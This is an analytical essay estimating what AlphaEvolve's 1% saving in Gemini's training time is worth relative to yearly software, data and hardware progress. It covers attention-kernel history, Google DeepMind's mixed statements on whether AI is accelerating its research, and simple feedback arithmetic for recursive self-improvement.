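Gundlach and colleagues didn't experiment with training data, which may account for much of the remaining progress. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that researchers' inventions get credit for "algorithmic progress" that came from better data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Llama 2 but is vastly more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Laboratories' spending on data also fits this explanation. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply data written or labeled by people, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as Millidge could tell.

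Millidge offered this as an opinion from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because losses on different collections of text aren't comparable.

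Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The joint improvement over the six years was a factor of only about 15; it would have been 44 if the two gains multiplied. A factor of 15 over six years is 1.57× a year, well below the 3× a year in the 2024 paper.

The result supports Millidge for small models. It is weaker evidence for frontier models, and Patel and Han give good reasons why. A small model can't learn much, so it benefits from carefully selected text. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and developers who select too strictly run out of text and have to repeat it dozens of times. Many recipe improvements also exist to keep very large runs from failing, so they save nothing in a small run. On the other hand, all but the earliest collections draw largely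 on the same web crawl, so the experiment leaves out synthetic data, text by paid experts, and the practice tasks used in post-training, on which laboratories now spend billions.

A discovery system could search for better filtering rules, much as Karpathy's autoresearch searched for better training code. But the best filter for a small model may be too strict for a large one.

The table below compares the yearly estimates. Their ranges aren't equivalent because some are statistical intervals, some cover different assumptions, and Epoch AI's and Scher's are personal judgments.

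| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments with recipes and data | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | 1.75–2.6× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Released models, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Released models, combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
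| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models | 16× or 60× | 2–200× |

Controlled experiments give the lowest rates, and estimates based on catching up give the highest. Some of the difference is real, because the experiments leave out post-training and most new data, while estimates from 2025 onward based on released models include at least some of both. Some of it is probably error, because models optimized for benchmarks look more efficient than they are. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pools three estimates for training with one for running finished models and gets about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. For a leading laboratory's training runs, 3× a year is a cautious estimate and 10× is plausible.

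### Hardware and spending

The rate of hardware improvement is much less open to dispute than that of software. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, after inflation, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar is averaged over all the AI chips that companies buy in a quarter, so it rises in spurts as buyers move to a new generation. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips came to make up most of the spending.

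Chip performance rises faster than chip prices. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, which Epoch AI calculates as 37 times the performance per dollar. Google's costs may not follow the average closely, because NVIDIA earns a high margin on its chips and Google's TPU v6e offers more performance per dollar than the average purchase.

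Training compute for frontier language models has grown much faster, by 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000× in total. Epoch AI attributes this to more chips, longer runs and better chips. In *Data on AI Models*, it identifies the number of chips as probably the largest factor since 2018. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, so most of the growth comes from companies spending more.

### Which rates to multiply

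The observed 5× yearly growth in training compute already includes the improvement in hardware, so multiplying it by the 1.49× yearly gain in computing per dollar would count that improvement twice. If a company spends 3.5 times as much as last year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, it can use 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2 times as much compute. This is close to the observed 5×, though partly by luck, because the rates cover different periods.

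*From AGI to ASI* (2026) does the calculation correctly with slightly different inputs. Hardware improves by about 1.5× a year and investment grows by about 2.5×, so compute grows by roughly 4× a year. Multiplying this by software progress gives the growth in *effective compute*, the amount of compute the old methods would have needed to get the same result. The paper's conservative total is 10× a year. If compute grows by 5×, software progress of 3× would make the total 15×, and 10× would make it 50×.

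Effective compute shows how fast capability can grow when spending grows too. The yearly fall in the cost of a fixed capability excludes spending growth and equals software progress multiplied by the improvement in hardware price-performance. If hardware price-performance improves 1.49× a year, the cost falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year with 3× software progress and about 15 with 10×.

Prices for using finished models provide a rough check, although running a model isn't the same as training one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then restricted the data to open models, to remove the effects of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3× a year, which they attributed to better software.

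If some methods save more compute at larger scale, part of the software progress appears only because training runs keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. Once compute stops growing, capability eventually stops rising too, however good the algorithms become. Multiplying compute growth by software progress still works for a year of normal compute growth. In a year without that growth, software progress would probably be slower than 3×, and nobody knows by how much.

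Faster kernels don't count as software progress, because they leave the number of operations unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their measure excludes FlashAttention for this reason, and it would exclude AlphaEvolve's tiling rule for Gemini too. A better kernel also doesn't raise a chip's rated performance per dollar, so the gain shows up as slightly more training compute from the same chips in the same time. Byrnes accordingly treats hardware-specific optimizations as a separate category. A 1% shorter run can still be compared with a year of software progress, because both lower the cost of reaching a capability, but it comes on top of the 3× or 10×.

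## The reported gains measured against a year of ordinary progress

At the cautious estimate of 3× a year, ordinary software progress cuts the compute needed for training by 1% about every three days. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time therefore equals about three days of that progress. However, this comparison mixes two kinds of progress, and the gain looks better when compared with other recent kernel work or measured in dollars.

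### Converting a gain into days

Suppose something improves by a factor *R* every year at a steady compound rate. After *d* days it has improved by a factor of *R*^(*d*/365). To find how many days of this match a single gain *g*, set the two equal and take logarithms:

days of progress = 365 × ln(*g*) ÷ ln(*R*)

To be converted into days of ordinary progress, a gain has to be a factor, the old training time or compute divided by the new. A run that is 1% shorter has a gain of 1/0.99, or 1.0101, whose natural logarithm is 0.01005. If ordinary progress is a factor of *R* = 3 per year, whose natural logarithm is 1.0986, the gain equals 365 × 0.01005 ÷ 1.0986, or 3.3 days of progress.

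The table uses Epoch AI's rates for hardware and training compute, and several of the estimates for software. The lowest rate is Steven Byrnes's guess, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that, excluding better data, changes to model designs, optimizers and the like have added only about 30% a year since the Transformer.

| Yardstick | Yearly factor | A 1% shorter run equals | 1% cuts that equal a full year |
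|---|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithms, Byrnes's guess | 1.3× | 14.0 days | 26 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 9.2 days | 40 |
| Software progress, small experiments | 1.57× | 8.1 days | 45 |
| Software progress, cautious estimate | 3× | 3.3 days | 109 |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5× | 2.3 days | 160 |
| Software progress, Anson Ho's best guess | 10× | 1.6 days | 229 |

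If software progress is 3× a year, Google would need about 109 separate 1% cuts, each measured on a run that already includes the earlier ones, to equal one year of it.

The 3.3 days are how long Google would have had to wait, on average, for ordinary software progress to produce the same 1% cut. They don't measure how much sooner the run finishes. A 1% cut would end a 100-day run one day sooner.

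The inputs are uncertain, but the result is small across their full range. A saving that rounds to 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which equals 1.7 to 5 days of ordinary progress if software improves 3× a year. Estimates of software progress run from 1.57× to 60× a year, so a 1% saving could equal anything from eight days to less than one. Combining the extremes of both ranges gives half a day to 12 days.

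Hardware improves in jumps, so the nine-day figure for it is an average over several years. A company that waited nine days in early 2024 would have gained nothing from better hardware.

The formula gives much bigger numbers for some other results. At 3× a year, the 11% saving from Karpathy's autoresearch is worth 38 days of ordinary progress, and Klarna's doubled training speed is worth 230. But Klarna may only have been catching up with other companies. Its model also got better, according to the AlphaEvolve team's May 2026 review, so the search must have changed more than kernel speed.

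### More arithmetic in less time

A faster kernel doesn't count as software progress, and it can even need more arithmetic than the kernel it replaces. The clearest example is FlashAttention, which people wrote by hand.

Attention calculates a score for every pair of tokens, turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix information from different tokens. Standard code writes the whole table of scores to the chip's main memory and reads it back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) splits the table into blocks that fit in fast memory and never stores the whole table. Because the weights depend on a sum over the entire row, it keeps a running sum and maximum, and corrects its earlier results as it processes each block. When training works backwards through the layer, FlashAttention recalculates the scores instead of loading them.

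FlashAttention made attention slightly less efficient when measured in operations, raising the arithmetic on a medium-sized version of GPT-2 by 13%, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations. But it cut traffic to and from main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and attention ran 5.7 times as fast, taking 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule does not change the number of operations, so its 1% gain is in addition to the yearly 3×. Subtracting the 1% from that figure therefore would not show how much human researchers contributed.

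The conversion into days can understate the value of a kernel that makes a new kind of model practical to train. With FlashAttention, Dao and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on texts four times as long in less time than the older software needed for the short ones, and the model predicted text better. A tiling rule that saves 1% is unlikely to make a new kind of model practical.

### Running to stay in place

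Byrnes groups FlashAttention, number formats and the division of work between chips as "optimizations", and argues that they can't keep compounding the way software progress seems to. He guesses that on fixed hardware they might make a careless first version 20 times as fast, and a version that engineers have worked on for months perhaps 3 times as fast. The gains then stop, because no chip can exceed 100% utilization and no number format can use less than one bit.

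Each new chip and each larger cluster brings new bottlenecks, and engineers have to work hard just to get utilization back to where it was. Byrnes compares them to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who runs as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

A reader's comment under the post, drafted largely by Claude, lists utilization figures that support this:

| Training run or system | Year | Chips | Utilization |
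|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | one V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100 | 39% |

The runs differ too much to show a reliable trend, but if utilization had grown at close to 3× a year, it would have passed 100% in little more than a year.

A run at 40% utilization, typical of this list, could become at most 2.5 times faster by eliminating waste. Software progress at 3× a year produces the same gain in 304 days. The gain is also equivalent to about 91 successive cuts of 1%, compared with 109 for a full year at 3×. Even a discovery system that made every kernel, transfer and schedule perfect would therefore contribute less than one year's worth of software progress.

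The practical limit is lower still, since NVIDIA's chips rarely exceed 85% of their peak even on matrix multiplication alone. Going from 40% to 85% of peak would be about a 2.1-fold increase.

A new number format can raise a chip's peak speed. If a chip performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, a developer who learns to train with 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed available. But the gain then depends on hardware that supports the format, which makes it difficult to divide the credit between the training method and the chip.

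### Counting the same gain twice

Dario Amodei described a stream of "compute multipliers" that make training cheaper and guessed that together they amount to about 4× a year. Responding to him, Byrnes suspects that some of these are also counted in the figures for hardware and compute growth.

In one of his examples, a company trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. The larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so utilization drops to 40%. Engineers find fixes that bring it back to 60%, which looks like a multiplier of 1.5. If the company had doubled its chips, it would now have twice the useful compute it started with. Multiplying that doubling by the engineers' 1.5 would give 3, because it counts the recovery but not the drop.

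His other example concerns a new chip that supports a more compact number format. Engineers adapt the training method to it, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. An outsider has already counted this saving as better hardware, since the chip's advertised performance per dollar is based on customers using the new format.

AlphaEvolve's rule beat the experts' rule for the same kernel, so the 1% is a real gain over what Google had. But when Google moves to its next TPU and AlphaEvolve finds another good rule, the new rule may only recover efficiency lost in the move. If so, multiplying the 1% gains reported for each generation would overstate the total improvement.

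Byrnes's accounting has its own weakness, because work with no visible effect on utilization may still be indispensable. Suppose a new chip runs at 35% utilization until engineers retune everything, and at 40% afterwards. The tuning adds nothing to a yearly chart that shows 40% before and after, but without it the company would lose an eighth of its training capacity. If discovery systems finished the tuning three months earlier, the company would gain about 11 days' worth of training at the full rate, once per generation of chips.

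Byrnes also roughly breaks down how Karpathy's nanochat matched GPT-2 seven years later at about a six-hundredth of the cost. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to optimizations. These are guesses that he chose to fit the total, and he says he has no experience of training language models. If they are about right, optimizations contributed about 14% a year. At that rate, a 1% saving like AlphaEvolve's equals 28 days of progress in optimizations, so it is a larger contribution relative to that category than to progress as a whole.

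### Kernels that people wrote

Kernel engineers once found much larger savings than 1%. In 2022, Dao and colleagues used their new FlashAttention kernel to train BERT-large, a language model from 2018, in 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.0 for the NVIDIA code that held the speed record. The gain was largest against the weakest baseline, as it is with AI-written kernels. Training medium-sized GPT-2 took 6.9 days with FlashAttention, compared with 11.5 using NVIDIA's large-model library, Megatron-LM, and 21.0 using the popular code from Hugging Face.

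*FlashAttention-2* (2023) divided the work better among the chip's processors and trained two small GPT-style models up to 1.3 times as fast as the first version. It reached 72% utilization on NVIDIA's A100.

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, points out that FlashAttention's speedups depend on the memory sizes and number formats of particular GPUs. The third version, written for the H100, doesn't run on the newer B200, so Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues redesigned the kernel in *FlashAttention-4* (2026).

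The B200 multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but is no faster at calculating exponentials, which attention needs to turn scores into weights. For a typical block, Zadouri and colleagues calculate that the B200 spends 1,024 clock cycles on each operation. At the H100's rate, the multiplication would take 2,048 cycles, so the exponentials could run at the same time and finish first. The B200 has no such slack, so Zadouri and colleagues compute 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial approximation on other circuits and skip most of the corrections to the running maximum.

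In the forward pass, the new kernel is 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of NVIDIA's library and reaches 71% of the chip's peak. *FlashAttention-2* reached nearly the same percentage on the A100, although its figure is for whole training runs and the new kernel's is for attention alone. Later versions of NVIDIA's library adopted many of the same techniques and now perform about as well.

The newest improvement is smaller again. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that beats FlashAttention-4 on the B200 by 7.3% on average. Language models train with causal attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. For causal attention, the new kernel is 8.0% faster in the backward pass and 1.5% slower in the forward pass. Since the backward pass takes about 2.5 times as much arithmetic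 as the forward pass, the two together would take about 5% less time. If attention takes 10% of the time in a training run, the run would be about 0.5% shorter.

The table converts these gains into days of software progress at a rate of 3× a year. The two most recent attention kernels have only been timed on their own, so their rows are estimates that assume attention takes 10% of the training run's time. The estimate for FlashAttention-4 also assumes its best speedup in both the forward and backward passes.

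| Change and baseline | Speedup factor of the training run | Days at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention over Megatron-LM, GPT-2 | 1.67 | 170 |
| FlashAttention over NVIDIA's record code, BERT | 1.15 | 46 |
| FlashAttention-2 over FlashAttention | up to 1.3 | up to 87 |
| FlashAttention-4 over NVIDIA's library | up to 1.02 | up to 8 |
| Stashuk and colleagues over FlashAttention-4 | 1.005 | 1.6 |
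| AlphaEvolve's tiling rule over the experts' rule | 1.01 | 3.3 |

Longer texts would make the gains from the attention kernels larger. Even so, AlphaEvolve's 1% looks normal for a mature kernel in the mid-2020s. Attention specialists are also now making only small gains, and they have had to start over with each generation of chips.

### How many discoveries a year would matter

A kernel that saves 1% does so on every run that uses it, but it adds to a laboratory's progress only once. If two laboratories both improve their training 3× a year and one also finds a single 1% saving, that laboratory moves 3.3 days ahead and stays there. To extend its lead, it has to keep finding savings that the other laboratory doesn't.

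| New 1% cuts per year | Extra yearly factor | Days gained per year at 3× | Time until a run at 40% utilization reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01× | 3.3 | 91 years |
| 12 | 1.13× | 40 | 7.6 years |
| 52 | 1.69× | 174 | 21 months |
| 109 | 3× | 365 | 10 months |

About 11 cuts a year, or nearly one a month, would make progress 10% faster than 3× a year. One a week would make it almost 50% faster, which would be strategically important. But if all of those cuts came from better use of the chips, they would reach the ceiling in 21 months. A laboratory could sustain that pace for longer only if new hardware kept introducing inefficiencies to remove, or if some of the discoveries reduced the amount of arithmetic needed, as better data or training methods do.

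People improve some mature software by several percent a year. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists the yearly gains of Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning and scheduling problems. From 2022 to 2025 its releases got 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster on the same machine, and the company did not credit AI in any of the announcements. The average is about 8.7% a year, equivalent to a 1% cut in running time every six weeks. Some gains take almost no work. Byrnes mentions that the NanoGPT speedrun got 9% faster in 2024 when a contestant switched to a newer version of PyTorch.

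Nobody outside the companies knows how often discovery systems find a 1% saving. In the NanoGPT speedrun, whose history is public, METR counts five contributions credited to AI, which account for a fairly small share of the total improvement. Hiverge's discovery system cut the record in a similar contest, for training a small image classifier, by about 23%, but METR doesn't consider that unusually large given the contest's history.

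In a separate note, METR warns that reports about systems such as AlphaEvolve favor successes and are hard to compare with what people would have achieved with similar effort. Counting announcements therefore won't show how much these systems have sped up AI training.

### What 1% is worth in money

Google DeepMind (2025) wrote when it launched AlphaEvolve that efficiency gains bring "considerable savings", which is plainly true at current spending. Google doesn't publish the cost of training Gemini, but Anthropic's spending gives an idea of the scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, one percent of which is about $400 million.

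This is an upper limit, because much of the bill pays for answering customers' requests. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on compute for research and development, which includes training, and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. If the split were still the same, research and development would take about $24 billion of the current bill, and 1% of that would be $240 million.

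Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If final runs took a quarter of the $24 billion, a 1% saving confined to them would be worth $60 million a year. A tiling rule would probably help many of the experiments too, since they use the same kernels, so a 1% saving is realistically worth between $60 million and $240 million a year.

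The company wouldn't necessarily get this back in cash. Chips it owns or rents on multi-year contracts cost the same whether or not a run ends early, so the benefit is extra computing. But the Chinese business outlet TMTPost (2026), citing a company filing, reports that Anthropic's bill for the quarter included $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost much more than the same capacity under long contracts. A company in that position can use a saving to rent less short-term compute.

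Either way, the search returns far more than it costs. Even $60 million would pay for a large team of kernel engineers, while the search takes only days of automated experiments. A 1% gain is also worth more as compute spending grows. In 2023 Anthropic spent $433 million on compute, and 1% of that was about $4 million.

Such a large sum can correspond to so few days because the spending is so large and grows so fast. At $40 billion a year, Anthropic spends $400 million in less than four days. Epoch AI estimates that the spending is growing 4× a year, which means it rises 1% every two and a half days.

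## Whether whole laboratories are moving faster

A laboratory that found a 1% saving every week might never announce any of the savings, but together they should make its models improve faster. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had looked for a speedup in its own research and found no significant one. The next month its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave much of the credit for the lab's recent progress to AI's help in building better AI. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because neither shows how much discovery systems contribute. A laboratory's overall pace varies too much for even fairly large gains to be visible in it.

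### Google's October finding

Google's safety policy sets thresholds for models that could accelerate or automate AI research, because progress might then move too fast for the people and institutions that oversee it. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google reports that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, but that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

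"End-to-end" means the whole path from an idea to a better model. Writing code much faster may not shorten that path much if the team has to wait for chips or for a long training run to finish.

Google's evidence includes an internal index of its models' capability, which had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Such an index usually combines scores on many tests, as Ho and colleagues' scale does. If AI were speeding up research, new models would arrive sooner or score higher than the old trend predicts.

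Argon scored above the trend. Decrypt reports that Google attributed this to more compute and more organizational investment, not to faster research by AI. In any case, one model above the trend is weak evidence that the trend has steepened, since individual models' scores vary around any trend.

Outside testing also shows a big jump. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 53 on the firm's Intelligence Index. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class, scored 30 and was by then more than seven months old. But Gemini 3.8 Flash had already reached 41, so almost half of the 23-point rise came before Argon.

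The score also depends on how much computation a model uses for each answer. Argon used an average of 62,000 tokens per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the same score with 27,000. A company can therefore raise its score without training its models more efficiently.

### Who writes the code

AI now writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which takes its figures from the 217-page safety report. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement, meaning AI did around three-quarters of the work, rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

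A similar figure for the whole company is easy to confuse with this one. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous fall. Engineers still had to approve that code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

The 88% figure measures how independently AI works, and it is compatible with very different speeds. Suppose every code change used to take an engineer an hour. If the 12% that no longer need a person take no time, and the other 88% still take an hour each, engineers get through the same changes 1.14 times as fast. If the 88% now take 20 minutes each, they get through them 3.4 times as fast.

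Writing code even 3.4 times as fast would have a limited effect on the laboratory's overall speed, by Amdahl's law. If writing code had taken a quarter of the time between an idea and a finished model, the total would fall by about 18%, and the laboratory would move 1.21 times as fast. The remaining three-quarters, including waiting for experiments and training runs, would take as long as before.

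Any speedup from AI tools also takes time to show up in released models. Code that AI wrote in September can't have helped much with Argon, which Artificial Analysis tested that month or earlier. If heavier use of AI since April has sped up research, much of the effect would appear only in models that Google releases in 2027. The October finding is therefore better evidence about the AI tools of 2025 and early 2026 than about current ones.

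### Kavukcuoglu's account

In a Financial Times interview, Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, attributed the lab's recent leap in capability and its faster releases to self-improvement. The newspaper Al Bayan published the interview, *DeepMind: Our AI Models Are Developing Themselves* (Morris, 2026), in Arabic on November 29.

Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that the interview gives no figure for the effect and does not directly quote Kavukcuoglu using the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which was the newspaper's summary. The only concrete benefit Faisal could add from the lab's earlier statements was AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time.

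Kavukcuoglu was more specific on Google DeepMind's podcast, published ten days before the interview. He said AI agents control part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, adds that the agents plan some of these experiments and evaluate the results. But Kavukcuoglu also described each generation of Gemini as a hand-built one-off, and said the lab was still far from a complete loop in which AI develops one generation after another without people. Google did not disclose the agents' share of the compute or how much of the recent gains came from automating research, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*.

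The podcast fits the safety report's second finding, since both describe partial automation with people still directing the work. The two sources conflict over what that automation has achieved so far, but Kavukcuoglu also offered a second explanation for the lab's progress that sounds much like Google's account of Argon. He told the Financial Times that no big change had made the lab good overnight. He said that six or seven months earlier, it had identified the investments it needed and made the right bets, which then succeeded one by one.

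The two statements also cover different periods and partly different things. Google wrote its report for Argon, whereas Kavukcuoglu spoke after the company had released three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. All four came out between October 13 and November 18. Each balances speed and depth differently, so they are closer to one family than to four successive advances. AI agents that help with tuning and debugging could well help Google finish such a family sooner, which would count as faster releases even if the best model were no better than the trend predicts.

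Both statements come from people with something at stake. Morris reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October after investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI this year. The head of its AI lab therefore has a reason to describe that spending as progress that builds on itself. The incentive is the opposite for the safety report, because a finding of strong acceleration could oblige Google to add safeguards. The report's finding is still better evidence, because it is based on a measured trend and comes with figures that outsiders can question.

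### How large a speedup an index can detect

A capability index has trouble with small gains because the models it compares differ in many ways at once. Suppose, as a rough model, that a laboratory's index rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute grows 15× a year, from 5× more training compute and 3× software progress, a single 1% saving moves the index forward by

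365 × ln(1/0.99) ÷ ln(15) = 1.4 days

The 1.4 days is less than the 3.3 days in the comparison with software progress alone, because growing compute also raises the index. On Artificial Analysis's scale, Google gained 23 points in a little over seven months. Even at that pace, 1.4 days is worth about a seventh of a point, and the firm reports these scores in whole points.

Many small savings would add up, but they could still escape notice for a long time. Imagine that the laboratory releases a model every three months, and that a typical model lands two months of progress above or below the trend. This scatter is invented, though it isn't extravagant for models that differ in size, purpose and luck. The laboratory fits a line through the five models it releases from the start to the end of a year. The standard error of the slope, which is the usual size of its random error, is

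scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances from the middle date) = 0.167 ÷ √0.625 = 0.21

with times in years and the normal slope set to 1. So the measured pace would typically be off by 21% through chance alone. To be reasonably confident that research had sped up, the laboratory would need to see a slope at least 40% above normal, even if it knew the earlier trend exactly.

A new 1% saving every week would not reach that threshold. Over a year, such savings would add only 19% to the slope of the 15× growth in effective compute, which is less than one standard error.

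| Gain from discovery systems | Increase in the slope of the index | Size in standard errors after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% saving a year | 0.4% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| One 1% saving a month | 4.5% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| One 1% saving a week | 19% | 0.9 | 2.2 |

The last column assumes nine quarterly models over two years, which reduces the standard error to about 9%. A weekly saving would then begin to become detectable about two years after it started. By then, a laboratory with such a system would have a large lead over an otherwise identical one without it.

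Halving the scatter to one month would halve the standard error and make the weekly savings visible after one year, but the monthly savings still wouldn't be visible after two. Google's finding of a steady slope is therefore good evidence against a doubling of its research pace, which would be hard to miss, but poor evidence against a speedup of 10% or 20%.

### Where the savings go

Laboratories also tend to use the time they save for more training instead of finishing early. If a kernel makes training 1% faster, engineers can train on about 1% more text in the same time. The model then gets slightly better, and anyone explaining the improvement would reasonably attribute it to more training compute.

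Google can't treat more compute and AI-assisted research as entirely separate explanations for Argon's score, because some of the compute came from the research. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule and scheduling formula both let Google get more computing out of the same machines, though neither gain is large enough to explain the score.

Steady growth in the index could also hide AI's help if research were getting harder. Perhaps the easy improvements are gone, and growth would have slowed without AI agents. Faster growth could also be wrongly credited to AI, since a company that doubles its budget would improve faster even if AI contributed nothing.

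Google DeepMind also made other changes in 2026. Schock reports that it moved away from separate teams for individual projects and toward a general approach to science and products. Several of Google's veteran researchers, including Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals, left after the summer's reorganization. An index of finished models reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

### What staff at other companies report

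Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and reported the results in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). On average, they said they used the company's Claude models in about 60% of their work and estimated that this made them 50% more productive.

Such estimates can be badly wrong. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still a good reason not to judge a laboratory's pace by its internal survey.

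A survey, even an accurate one, measures the time people save on their tasks, which is not what Google's index measures. A laboratory whose engineers are 50% more productive may get new models only slightly sooner if a shortage of chips delays its experiments.

### Coding assistants and discovery systems

None of these figures separates discovery systems from ordinary coding assistants, which write what an engineer asks for, usually in a single attempt, and leave the engineer to check it. Google's 75% covers all AI-written code, most of which is presumably routine work by assistants and agents.

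The amount of code is an especially poor measure of what a discovery system contributes. AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula affects Google's whole fleet of machines, but it fits on one line, so it would add no more to a count of code than a trivial one-line change.

To measure how much discovery systems contribute, a laboratory would have to record every change it adopts, how it found the change, and how much time or compute the change saves in the current training code. It could then take a recent training recipe, replace the AI-discovered parts with the best human versions, and time both recipes over a few hundred steps. This test would take little compute for kernels, because their effect shows up within a few steps. For changes to data or training methods, it would need full runs at several sizes, and the human versions would have to receive as much effort as the search did.

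## Whether small gains can build on each other

People take a 1% saving seriously mainly because it could lead to more savings, and even an exact count of what discovery systems have saved so far could miss this. Novikov and colleagues point out that Gemini, working through AlphaEvolve, improved its own training with the new tiling rule. That saving could help produce a better model, which could then find further savings.

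### The arithmetic of feedback

Suppose that each round of improvement yields *r* times the gain of the round before. If the first gain is 1%, the next is *r* × 1%, the one after that is *r*² × 1%, and so on. For *r* below 1, all the rounds together add up to

total gain = 1% ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The table simply adds the percentages, so its larger totals are somewhat too low.

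| *r* | Total after 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 8.8% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | none |
| 1.1 | 6.1% | 57% | none |

The value of *r* is very hard to estimate from the first few rounds. After five rounds, a loop whose total gain will level off at 10% and one whose gain will never level off are only 2 percentage points apart, a difference nobody could detect in a laboratory's overall pace. The gains also take a long time to add up. At *r* = 0.9, reaching nine-tenths of the 10% takes 22 rounds, or 11 years if every round needs a new model and lasts six months.

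It is possible to make a rough estimate of today's *r*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* divides the feedback loop into three links, and multiplying their strengths gives *r*:

- Cheaper training makes models more capable. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, 1% more effective compute adds about 0.065 points.
- More capable models add to research effort, by about 9% for each point on the index.
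- More research effort leads to better software. An increase of 1% eventually makes training about 1% more efficient.

A saving of 1% therefore leads to a further saving of 0.065 × 9 × 1, or about 0.59%. With *r* = 0.59, the first 1% grows to about 2.4% in total. At 3× a year, that equals eight days of ordinary software progress, compared with three days for the first 1% alone.

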